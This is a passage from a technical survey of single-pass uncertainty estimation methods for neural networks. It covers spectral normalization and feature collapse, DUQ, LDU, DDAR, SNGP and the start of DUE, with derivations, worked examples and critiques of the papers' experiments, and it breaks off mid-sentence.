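A residual block adds a learned correction to its input, $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. If the branch $g_l$ is $\alpha$-Lipschitz, it never multiplies a distance by more than $\alpha$, so two inputs at distance $d$ receive corrections that differ by at most $\alpha d$. After the block, the distance between them lies between $(1-\alpha)d$ and $(1+\alpha)d$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the block therefore cannot map distinct inputs to the same point.

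Stacking blocks multiplies these factors. The proposition that Liu and colleagues use, which they take from earlier work, covers a feature extractor with $L-1$ residual blocks whose features have as many dimensions as the input. If every branch is $\alpha$-Lipschitz, the extractor satisfies the bi-Lipschitz inequality with

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{L-1}, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{L-1}$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With 12 blocks, the number in the Wide ResNet that several of these papers train on CIFAR-10, the bounds are:

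| Branch bound $\alpha$ | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-12}$ | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the proposition guarantees a feature distance of at least 1 only for inputs at least 4,096 units from the training data. Two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart could have feature distances that differ by a factor of more than 500,000. These are worst cases, and trained networks probably stay well within these bounds. Still, a mapping can satisfy the inequality and come close enough to collapse to mislead any output layer that measures distance.

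Spectral normalization is used to keep $\alpha$ small. A matrix $W$ can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. ReLU never increases distances, so a branch of the form $\text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the spectral norm of $W$.

Computing this value exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method uses power iteration. It multiplies a vector by $W$ and by its transpose in turn, rescaling the result to unit length each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the amount of stretching there gives the estimate $\hat\lambda$. One round per training step is usually enough, because the weights change only slightly between steps. The method then rescales the weights:

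$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} c\,W/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c \\ W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The user chooses the bound $c$. A matrix with an estimated norm of 4 is multiplied by 0.24 if $c = 0.95$ and by 0.75 if $c = 3$, and it is unchanged if $c = 6$.

Spectral normalization sets only an upper limit on how far a layer stretches distances. It does not prevent collapse by itself, since a matrix of zeros also satisfies this limit. The lower bound comes from the residual connection, which carries the input forward unchanged, and spectral normalization keeps the residual branch from cancelling that input. LeNet and VGG-16 have no residual connections, so normalizing their weights would not produce a lower bound.

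### What the guarantee loses in practice

The proposition requires $\alpha < 1$, but practitioners rarely impose it on image classifiers. According to Smith and colleagues, earlier work on distance-aware networks typically set $c$ between 3 and 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used $c = 3$ for DUE on CIFAR-10 and describe it as the lowest value that did not significantly hurt accuracy. They used $c = 0.95$ for toy problems and a small medical regression task. Liu and colleagues treat $c$ as a setting to tune on validation data.

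Accuracy is the main reason to use a loose bound. A small bound pushes every block towards the identity mapping and limits what the network can learn. In Smith and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% with a bound of 0.9, 95.7% with a bound of 3 and 95.5% without normalization. The strict bound produced about 28% more errors than the loose one.

If a branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 or more, there is no longer a lower bound. For example, the branch $g(x) = -x$ has a constant of 1, and a residual block $x + g(x)$ that contains it maps every input to zero. The upper bound still holds but becomes almost meaningless. Each block of DUE's CIFAR-10 network has two convolutions, so $c = 3$ allows the branch to stretch distances by a factor of 9, before counting batch normalization. The whole block can then stretch them by a factor of 10, and 12 blocks by $10^{12}$. At such settings,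 spectral normalization can only make collapse less likely by keeping the weights moderate, and experiments disagree about how much it helps.

Convolutions weaken the guarantee even when $c$ is small. Power iteration works as described for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. For larger convolutions, DUE uses an approximation that gives a lower bound on the true norm, so rescaling can leave the norm above $c$. If the true norm is 4 but the estimate is 3.2, normalizing to $c = 0.95$ leaves a norm of 1.19, so the guarantee no longer holds.

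Batch normalization, a standard component of residual networks, leaves a larger gap in the constraint. It divides each channel of the features by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned weight, so it can stretch distances a great deal when the standard deviation is small. SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the batch normalization layers of 15 Wide ResNets trained without any constraint, and found that 95% of channels multiplied distances by more than 1, some by up to about 12. A convolution limited to 0.95 and followed by a layer with a factor of 12 can stretch distances about 11-fold. DUE therefore applies the same rescaling to the batch normalization weights.

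### Why downsampling rules out the strict guarantee

Even with perfect normalization, the proposition would not apply to image classifiers, because it assumes that features have as many dimensions as inputs. The Wide ResNet, for example, reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 640 features.

Smith and colleagues prove that no function from a space of $n$ dimensions to one of fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and gives different inputs different outputs, but a theorem of Brouwer implies that no continuous function into a space with fewer dimensions can keep all inputs distinct. Liu and colleagues cite this result in their 2022 paper and conclude that strict distance preservation is impossible. They add that it is probably undesirable too, because a network has to discard some information to generalize well.

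Moving an image in small steps shows where the collapse happens. Near any image, the network's response to tiny changes is approximately linear, with 3,072 inputs and 640 outputs, so at least 2,432 independent directions leave the features unchanged, up to an error proportional to the square of the step length. Taking many steps of length $\varepsilon$ along such directions, over a total distance $C$, changes the features by an amount proportional only to $C\varepsilon$. Small enough steps therefore produce two images that are far apart but have nearly identical features.

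The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that any of them are natural images. To see which differences survive, Smith and colleagues split images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). A downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer followed by a step that discards some rows and columns, such as every second one. The smaller image can hold only the coarser patterns. Fine detail disappears if the network blurs the image first, and otherwise turns into false coarse patterns, called aliasing. Two images that differ only in fine detail may therefore collapse, while images that differ in coarse structure can stay apart if the residual blocks preserve those differences.

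Smith and colleagues' main theorem states that they do. Let $H_u$ be a filter that removes all frequencies above a cutoff $u$. If the branch's Lipschitz constant is below 1, then for some constant $L > 0$

$$L\,\lVert H_u(x) - H_u(y)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert H_u(f(x)) - H_u(f(y))\rVert$$

where $f$ is the block. The theorem requires the difference between the two images to be low-frequency dominant, meaning that no other band of the same width contains more of it. This condition is needed because of the ReLU. Convolutions treat each frequency separately, but a ReLU mixes them and could turn a large fine difference into a coarse one that cancels the original.

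As stated, this condition is too weak. Suppose one row of four pixels has the values 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and $-0.9$, and another is all zeros. The average of their difference is 0.6, and each of its other three frequency components has a size of 0.5, so the lowest frequency dominates. If the branch applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by $-8/11$, its Lipschitz constant is 0.73, and the block turns the first row into 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and $-0.9$. Both rows now average zero, so the coarse difference has vanished. A safer condition, which follows from the triangle inequality, is that the coarse part's share of the difference's total length must exceed the branch's Lipschitz constant. In this example, the share is only 0.57.

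### What trained networks do

Because of this gap, the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked whether each residual branch shrank the coarse differences between pairs of images, since a branch that shrinks them cannot cancel them. With a bound below 1, every pair passed in every block they checked, to two decimal places, even though the dominance condition often failed. The condition held for 66% of the CIFAR-10 inputs and 86% of the Fashion-MNIST inputs, but for fewer than 20% in some hidden layers.

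For the looser bounds used in practice, results differ between datasets. In the first block of the MNIST networks, only 55% to 69% of pairs passed when the bound was 3 or more or there was no normalization. On CIFAR-10, all pairs passed at every setting, including no normalization. Smith and colleagues think the results explain why networks with a loose bound seem to escape collapse. But since the unconstrained CIFAR-10 network also passed, the test gives no evidence that spectral normalization was responsible there. Smith and colleagues also observed that networks with loose bounds failed the test more often early in training and mostly passed it by the end, but they had no theoretical explanation for this.

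Smith and colleagues also searched for collapse directly, because natural images in a dataset are not the hardest test. Their algorithm starts from a real image, takes a random step and removes the part of the step that would change the distance from the original features. Repeating this many times moves the image while changing its features very little. When they moved CIFAR-10 images by a distance of about 4.5, the features moved by 0.89 in networks with a bound of 0.9 and by 0.71 in networks with a bound of 6, so a tighter bound gave somewhat more resistance to collapse.

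The search results did not match the frequency theory, however. When Smith and colleagues restricted the search to coarse changes, the features moved less than they did for fine changes (0.63 against 0.90 with the bound of 0.9), although coarse differences were supposed to be protected. They attribute this to hidden layers in which the dominance condition fails. To test this explanation, they added filters after every residual block to remove high frequencies. The search could then no longer find coarse changes that left the features in place, but the network lost much of its accuracy.

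## Distance to class centroids: DUQ and later prototype methods

DUQ keeps the feature extractor but replaces the softmax output layer with distances to class centroids, and it assigns each input to the class with the nearest centroid. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, built it on radial basis function (RBF) networks, an idea from the 1990s that researchers had largely abandoned because the networks were hard to train.

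### How DUQ scores an input

DUQ gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$, which is a vector of $n$ numbers, and a weight matrix $W_c$ that projects the features into the same space. A kernel then measures how close the two are:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel equals 1 when the projected features coincide with the centroid and falls towards 0 as they move away, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and treats that value as its certainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) uses $1 - \max_c K_c$ as DUQ's uncertainty score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values do not have to sum to 1. They can all be close to 0, which means that the input fits none of the known classes.

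The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \,\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Since $-\log K_c$ is the squared distance divided by $2n\sigma^2$, the gradient pulling an example toward its own centroid grows with its distance from that centroid. In older RBF networks the gradient shrank with distance, which was one reason they trained badly. The other term of the loss pushes examples away from the centroids of wrong classes.

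Gradient descent trains the network and the matrices, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's projected features. After every batch, DUQ updates

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma) B_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c h(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

where $B_c$ is the number of examples of class $c$ in the batch and the sum runs over those examples. With $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.999, a single batch barely moves a centroid, and this keeps training stable. The loss alone would still drive the centroids apart without end, so DUQ also penalizes large network weights.

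The last ingredient is the two-sided gradient penalty, which discourages feature collapse:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

Van Amersfoort and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to the sum of the kernel values because the gradient of a single number takes little compute. Penalizing the gradient of the features directly would have required a noisy estimate, which worked on toy data but not consistently on larger datasets. As a side effect, a training example that sits exactly on its centroid, far from the other centroids, incurs almost the full penalty $\lambda$, because the kernel is flat at its peak and the gradient there is near zero. The penalty therefore works against the classification loss, which pulls examples toward their centroids.

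The penalty can also reduce accuracy, because it may force the network to represent irrelevant differences. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the training data do not always show which differences are irrelevant. When a variable is unrelated to the label, an extreme value should still trigger a warning if the variable is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

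### Between two centroids, or far from both

Suppose that the projected space has two dimensions, that both classes use the same projection, and that $\sigma = 0.5$. The kernel is then $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the centroid. With class A's centroid at $(-2, 0)$ and class B's at $(2, 0)$, three inputs score as follows:

| Input | Projected features | $K_A$ | $K_B$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
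| Typical of A | $(-1.8, 0.1)$ | 0.95 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | $(0, 0)$ | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Far from both | $(0, 6)$ | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |

DUQ rejects the ambiguous input and the distant one with almost the same score, although more training data would help only with the distant one. An input at $(-2, 2)$, which lies to one side of class A and away from the training data, gets exactly the same score as the midpoint, 0.98, because its nearest centroid is also 2 units away.

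Training reduces the problem when ambiguous examples are common. If half of the examples at the midpoint have the label A and half B, their average loss is 4.02. The lowest possible loss is 1.39, which requires both kernel values to be 0.5 and hence a distance of 0.83 to each centroid. The network can reach this loss by moving the centroids closer together, and van Amersfoort and colleagues observed this on two overlapping Gaussian blobs. The ambiguous input then scores 0.5, well below the distant one. But an unfamiliar input 0.83 units from either centroid, on the side away from the midpoint, also scores 0.5, so the score still doesn't distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

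Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble can try to separate them by comparing the entropy of each member's predictions with the disagreement between members. Gillis and Trappenberg make the related point that single-pass methods in general do not represent multi-modal epistemic uncertainty, meaning several competing explanations of the same data.

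### The original experiments

Van Amersfoort and colleagues first tested DUQ on the two-moons problem, in which two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its members generalized in nearly the same way. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ was also certain in regions far from the data, and a one-sided penalty, which limited only large gradients, did not help.

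They then tested OOD detection on images. A small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST had to tell its clothing pictures from MNIST digits, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell its photographs from SVHN's house numbers. The ensembles used the same feature extractors as DUQ and were scored by predictive entropy. The AUROC results were:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
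|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On Fashion-MNIST, DUQ's large lead comes almost entirely from the distance-based output. The best penalty added 0.007, which is no more than the variation between runs, and stronger penalties made detection worse. The penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where DUQ without it did worse than an ordinary softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, so the network gains more by collapsing different images onto one centroid. They also suspect that harder data make ensemble members more diverse. Ensembles of 10 and 15 members reached 0.941 and 0.942, ahead of DUQ.

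The gain on CIFAR-10 came with lower accuracy. Without the penalty, DUQ matched the softmax network (94.2% against 94.1%), but with it DUQ fell to 93.2%, while the ensemble reached 95.2%. The separation was also incomplete. Most CIFAR-10 images had kernel values very close to 1, but the values for SVHN images were spread about evenly over the whole range, so a fair number of those images were still close to a centroid.

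How $\lambda$ was chosen matters for judging such results, since tuning it on the unfamiliar images used in the test would give the method an unfair advantage. For Fashion-MNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues tuned it on a third dataset of letters. For CIFAR-10, they used no unfamiliar images and chose the value for which uncertainty best separated right from wrong predictions on validation data. This is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs a deployed model will meet.

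### Many classes, regression and training cost

DUQ's first tests used datasets with only ten classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network, ResNet-50, failed to converge to a model of reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Training eventually worked with spectral normalization, a pretrained feature extractor and careful tuning. With SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.887, above an ensemble's 0.829 and close to DDU's 0.896. However, the spread in DUQ's AUROC was 0.063, about four times that of DDU.

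DUQ can sometimes learn CIFAR-100, however. A later comparison, described below, lists a DUQ model with 79.7% accuracy, slightly below a softmax network's 80.4%. The DUQ model had the worst calibration of all the methods tested, with an ECE of 0.112.

The class-specific matrices are another obstacle to scaling. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each matrix was 512 by 512, or about 262,000 weights. The ten matrices together had 2.6 million weights, far fewer than the roughly 11 million in a ResNet-18, but a thousand classes would require 262 million.

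DUQ saves little computation during training. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which raised the time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds on the original hardware, compared with 105 seconds for a five-member ensemble. DUQ needs less computation at test time because it makes only one forward pass.

Regression poses a more basic problem, because a task that predicts a depth or a price has no classes to attach centroids to. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) lists DUQ as a method for image classification only. Its method, LDU, still uses reference points in feature space, but doesn't tie them to classes and drops the Lipschitz constraint.

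### LDU: prototypes without a Lipschitz constraint

LDU inserts a layer of $m$ trainable vectors, called prototypes, just before the output layer. For each prototype $p_i$, the layer computes the cosine similarity $S$ between $p_i$ and the features, then outputs $e^{-S}$. A linear layer turns these $m$ numbers into class scores or a regression value. Because the prototypes are not tied to classes, $m$ can be chosen freely and the same design works for classification and regression.

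A small additional output learns to predict the network's error on each training example, and this prediction is the uncertainty score. Further loss terms push the prototypes apart and keep an input's representation from depending on only one of them.

Franchi and colleagues had a practical reason to avoid the Lipschitz constraint. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, it cut the overlap between predicted and true regions on the Cityscapes street scenes from 76.8% to 58.4%. LDU kept the overlap at 76.6%.

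Their theoretical reason is weaker. They cite a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small Lipschitz constant concentrate around their mean when the inputs are Gaussian, and infer that small constants increase feature collapse. But halving every feature halves the Lipschitz constant without merging any inputs that were separate before. An output layer's ability to tell inputs apart depends on the relative distances between their features, which the theorem does not cover.

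LDU's evidence on feature collapse comes from two small networks trained on the two moons dataset, both about 99% accurate. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, the classes overlapped in the ordinary network and separated in the one with prototypes. The plot shows only the training classes, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The overlap may also be an effect of the projection, because a linear output layer could not reach 99% accuracy if the classes overlapped in the full feature space. Franchi and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees that the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stay separate.

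LDU's uncertainty does not automatically grow with distance either. On the two moons dataset, it was high only between the classes until Franchi and colleagues retrained the error-predicting output on artificial outliers, which they did only for this toy problem. Cosine similarity adds to the difficulty because it depends only on a feature vector's direction, so a vector ten times as long as a familiar one, in the same direction, has the same similarity to every prototype.

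LDU with 128 prototypes distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.851 for a deep ensemble and 0.845 for DUQ. There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. AUROC fell from 0.848 with 16 prototypes to 0.813 with 32, although Franchi and colleagues say that detection improves with more prototypes. All the networks were about 88% to 90% accurate, well below the 94% that the DUQ experiments reached with a similar ResNet-18. Even the ordinary network had an ECE of 0.51, which is implausibly high for that accuracy.

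The segmentation results are more useful because few single-pass methods had been tried on that task. On synthetic driving scenes with unfamiliar objects, LDU had an AUROC of 0.882 against the ensemble's 0.871, and in severe weather it had 0.711 against 0.610. For estimating depth from one photograph, LDU's best setting and a single network that predicted its own variance both ranked their errors as well as an ensemble of three networks. The depth test is therefore not evidence that the prototypes helped.

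### DDAR: a prototype layer in front of DUQ

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) combined the two designs in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. Their method, DDAR, computes the same exponentiated cosine similarities as LDU and feeds them to DUQ's kernels in place of the raw features. It keeps DUQ's one-against-all loss and moving-average centroids but drops the gradient penalty. Two extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes different from one another and to spread each input's similarities over several prototypes. The first term has the wrong sign as printed, since minimizing it would make the prototypes more alike.

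Zhang and colleagues claim that the prototype layer preserves distances, but their proposition gives only an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch them, which does not prevent collapse. Like LDU's prototype layer, it ignores the length of a feature vector, so it merges inputs whose feature vectors differ only in length.

The direct evidence that DDAR avoids collapse is again a plot of the two moons, this time with a separate cluster of unfamiliar points. An ordinary network mapped these points onto a class, whereas DDAR's prototype layer kept the groups apart. However, the feature extractor had 12 residual layers, and residual connections help preserve distances on their own, so the plot does not support the claim that DDAR works with any architecture.

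For image classification, Zhang and colleagues compared OOD detection against SVHN, averaging AUROC over five runs:

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.928 | 0.763 |
| DUQ | 0.939 | 0.777 |
| LDU | 0.945 | 0.822 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 0.949 | 0.829 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.947 | 0.832 |

DDAR and the ensemble differ by less than the variation between runs, and LDU is close behind. DDAR's clearest gain is over DUQ on CIFAR-100, where DUQ had performed poorly. How much of this gain comes from the prototypes is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues vary the extra loss terms in their ablations but never remove the prototype layer. They also say they used a small fully connected network for every method, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies around 96% on CIFAR-10.

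Zhang and colleagues also tested DDAR on text. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognize 150 kinds of user request and measured how well each method detected requests outside that list. DDAR and SNGP both had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.917 for DUQ. With 64 prototypes instead of 256, DDAR's AUROC fell to 0.961.

### Centroids in every layer

DUQ and DDAR measure distance to class centroids only at the end of the network. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) uses RBF units in every layer, each comparing the layer's input with a centroid. Earlier networks of this type had so many centroids that they overfitted quickly, and they needed special initialization.

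With ordinary training, the network also learned to place centroids near only $C - 1$ of the $C$ classes. Training probably stops there because the network can assign any input far from every centroid to the remaining class. But unfamiliar inputs also lie far from every centroid, so the network would confuse them with that class. A one-against-all loss like DUQ's avoided this on the two moons dataset, where the network became confident in a single class near each crescent. The confident regions still extended well beyond the data, much as they had in DUQ without its two-sided penalty.

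## Gaussian process output layers: SNGP and DUE

DUQ and its successors compare an input with a small set of learned reference points. An exact Gaussian process (GP) output layer compares the input's features with those of every training example and returns a mean and a variance for each class score. SNGP and DUE both put a GP layer on top of a residual network with spectral normalization. An exact GP requires too much computation for large datasets, so both methods approximate it, but in different ways.

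### How a Gaussian process predicts

A GP treats the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, and its kernel supplies their correlations. SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel on the features:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert^2\right)$$

Before the model sees any labels, the function has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. The number $\sigma$ is the kernel amplitude. For regression with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the labels change the mean and variance at a new input to

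$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x) = \sigma^2 - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

As before, $K$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training points. The vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds those between the new input and each training point. With a single training point whose label is 1, an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the predictions depend on distance as follows:

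| Distance in feature space | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from all the training points, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_*$ is close to zero, so the mean is also close to zero and the variance stays close to its prior value. The labels do not appear in the variance formula, so with a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the training points lie.

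In a classifier, a mean of zero for every class gives equal logits and so equal class probabilities, which is the best prediction under the worst-case argument. In regression, the prediction moves towards zero, which may explain SNGP's large error in Slavutsky and Blei's test.

These formulas are hard to use in a deep classifier for two reasons. First, $K$ has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Second, the formulas assume Gaussian noise around a numerical label, which does not fit class labels.

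### SNGP: replacing the kernel with random features

SNGP avoids the large matrix by approximating the GP with a linear model on $D$ random features. Each one is a cosine wave across the feature space, with a random direction and frequency given by a vector $w_j$ and a random offset $b_j$:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos\big(w_j \cdot h(x) + b_j\big)$$

SNGP draws the entries of $w_j$ from a standard normal distribution and $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and never trains them. These are random Fourier features. They work because of a trigonometric identity, by which the product of one feature's values at two inputs is

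$$\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x') = \tfrac{\sigma^2}{D}\Big[\cos\big(w_j\cdot(h - h')\big) + \cos\big(w_j\cdot(h + h') + 2b_j\big)\Big]$$

with $h$ and $h'$ short for $h(x)$ and $h(x')$. Over random offsets, the second cosine averages to zero. Over normally distributed directions, the first averages to $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$. Adding up the products for all $D$ features therefore gives approximately the kernel value $k(x, x')$.

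Liu and colleagues use 1,024 features, which gives the approximate kernel a typical error of about $0.03\,\sigma^2$ for two distant inputs, where the exact kernel would be almost zero. As a result, the GP does not fully return to its prior far from the training data. If all the training data sat in one tight cluster with a logit of 10, the logit far away would fluctuate by about 0.3 around zero. In a one-dimensional regression test, Liu and colleagues found that their approximation behaved like an exact GP apart from some periodic ripples.

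The logit of class $k$ is an ordinary weighted sum of these features, $\phi(x)\cdot\beta_k$. Gradient descent trains the weights $\beta_k$ together with the feature extractor, as it would in a standard network. The GP prior becomes a normal prior on each weight with mean 0 and precision $\tau$, where precision is the inverse of variance. (Liu and colleagues' notation for $\tau$ varies between a variance and a precision.) During training, this prior amounts to adding a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

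$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \frac{\tau}{2}\sum_k\lVert\beta_k\rVert^2$$

Replacing the output layer in this way already stops the logits from growing in proportion to the length of the feature vector $h(x)$. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so $\phi(x)$ has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ however long $h(x)$ is, and the logits of a trained SNGP model are therefore bounded.

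### The Laplace posterior

Many different weights would fit the training data almost equally well, and SNGP takes its variance from that remaining freedom. The Laplace approximation represents it by a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, whose spread depends on how sharply the loss curves there. With two classes and one set of weights $\beta$, the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of this distribution satisfies

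$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^N \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the first class for training example $i$. The matrix on the left is the posterior precision. It starts at $\tau I$, and each example adds precision along the direction of its own random features. SNGP needs only one pass through the data to compute the sum, so it adds up the contributions batch by batch during the last training epoch and inverts the matrix once at the end.

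Strictly, the feature extractor should stay frozen during that epoch, since the formula assumes fixed features. Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train it had no significant effect, probably because the features have settled by then.

The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is 0.25 for an example at the decision boundary, about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999, so examples that the network classifies with near certainty add very little precision. Suppose that 5,000 training images share the same features and that $\sigma^2$ and $\tau$ are both 1. If the model gives each image a probability of 0.99, the variance at those features is 0.02, compared with about 1 far away. If the probability is 0.9999, the variance is 0.67. A network with near-zero training loss can therefore have nearly as much variance on familiar inputs as on unfamiliar ones.

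The 2020 version of SNGP differed in three ways. Liu and colleagues gave each class its own covariance matrix, fixed the amplitude and the prior precision at 1, and replaced the plain sum with a moving average:

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\hat\Sigma^{-1} + m\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

with a small coefficient $m$. Over many batches, this average settles near the contribution of a single batch, so the variance depends on the batch size and not on how much data there is. The prior's contribution also fades a little with every step. In 2022, Liu and colleagues recommended the moving average only for a model that keeps learning from an endless stream of data.

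### From variance to probabilities

For a new input, SNGP computes the logits and the variance from the same random features:

$$\text{logit}_k(x) = \phi(x)\cdot\beta_k, \qquad \text{var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

Liu and colleagues show that, under squared loss, these formulas equal the GP formulas above with the approximate kernel in place of the exact one. Far from the data, the variance rises to about $\sigma^2/\tau$. Only this ratio of $\sigma^2$ to $\tau$ affects the model, because a larger amplitude with proportionally smaller weights gives the same logits.

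The last step turns a mean and a variance into probabilities. One way is to draw several sets of logits from the Gaussian distribution, apply the softmax to each and average the results. This is cheap because only the output layer has to repeat its work, and the 2020 version did it with 10 samples. The 2022 version uses a formula known as the mean-field approximation:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\text{var}(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8}$$

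The constant comes from approximating the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve, whose average over a Gaussian has a closed form. Liu and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly.

With two classes, one can apply the formula to the gap between the logits. For a gap of 4, it gives these confidences:

| Variance | Divisor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
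| 20 | 2.98 | 0.79 |

A variance of 1 has almost no effect on the confidence, and the variance would have to be about 245 to lower the confidence to 0.6. If $\sigma^2/\tau$ is 1, as in the 2020 version's posterior formula, the variance can't rise much above 1, so nearly all of the drop in confidence on unfamiliar inputs has to come from the logits shrinking towards zero. Whether the variance usefully lowers confidence therefore depends on the kernel amplitude.

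Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude $\sigma$ after training, by minimizing NLL on a small held-out set from the training distribution. They don't estimate it from the training data because a large network fits those data too closely for its variance there to be reliable. They compare the amplitude to the temperature in temperature scaling, since both divide the logits. Unlike a temperature, which is the same for every input, SNGP's divisor grows with the variance.

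This tuning calibrates the model only on familiar inputs. The tuned value also sets how much the model lowers its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and the held-out data can't be used to check whether that reduction is right.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection. They suggest that this is because multiplying every variance by the same constant leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. This holds for ranking by variance, but their main tests ranked inputs by softmax confidence, which also depends on the logits. For example, an unfamiliar input with a logit gap of 4 and a variance of 20 has a confidence of 0.79, while an ambiguous but familiar input with a gap of 2 and a variance of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.88. The unfamiliar input therefore ranks as less certain. Dividing both variances by 20 changes the confidences to 0.97 and 0.88, which reverses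 the order. Such reversals were presumably rare in the experiments, or cancelled out.

The GP layer can only measure distances that the feature extractor preserves. Liu and colleagues showed this on two-dimensional problems with a 12-layer residual network. When they added the GP layer without spectral normalization, the model's uncertainty still depended largely on distance from the decision boundary. When they added both, the uncertainty looked much like that of an exact GP on the inputs.

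### DUE: a few points that stand in for the data

DUE, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the kernel and shrinks the dataset instead. It represents the training data by $m$ inducing points, which are learned locations $Z$ in feature space, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those locations, with mean $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance $S$. If the GP's prior mean is zero, the prediction at a new input is

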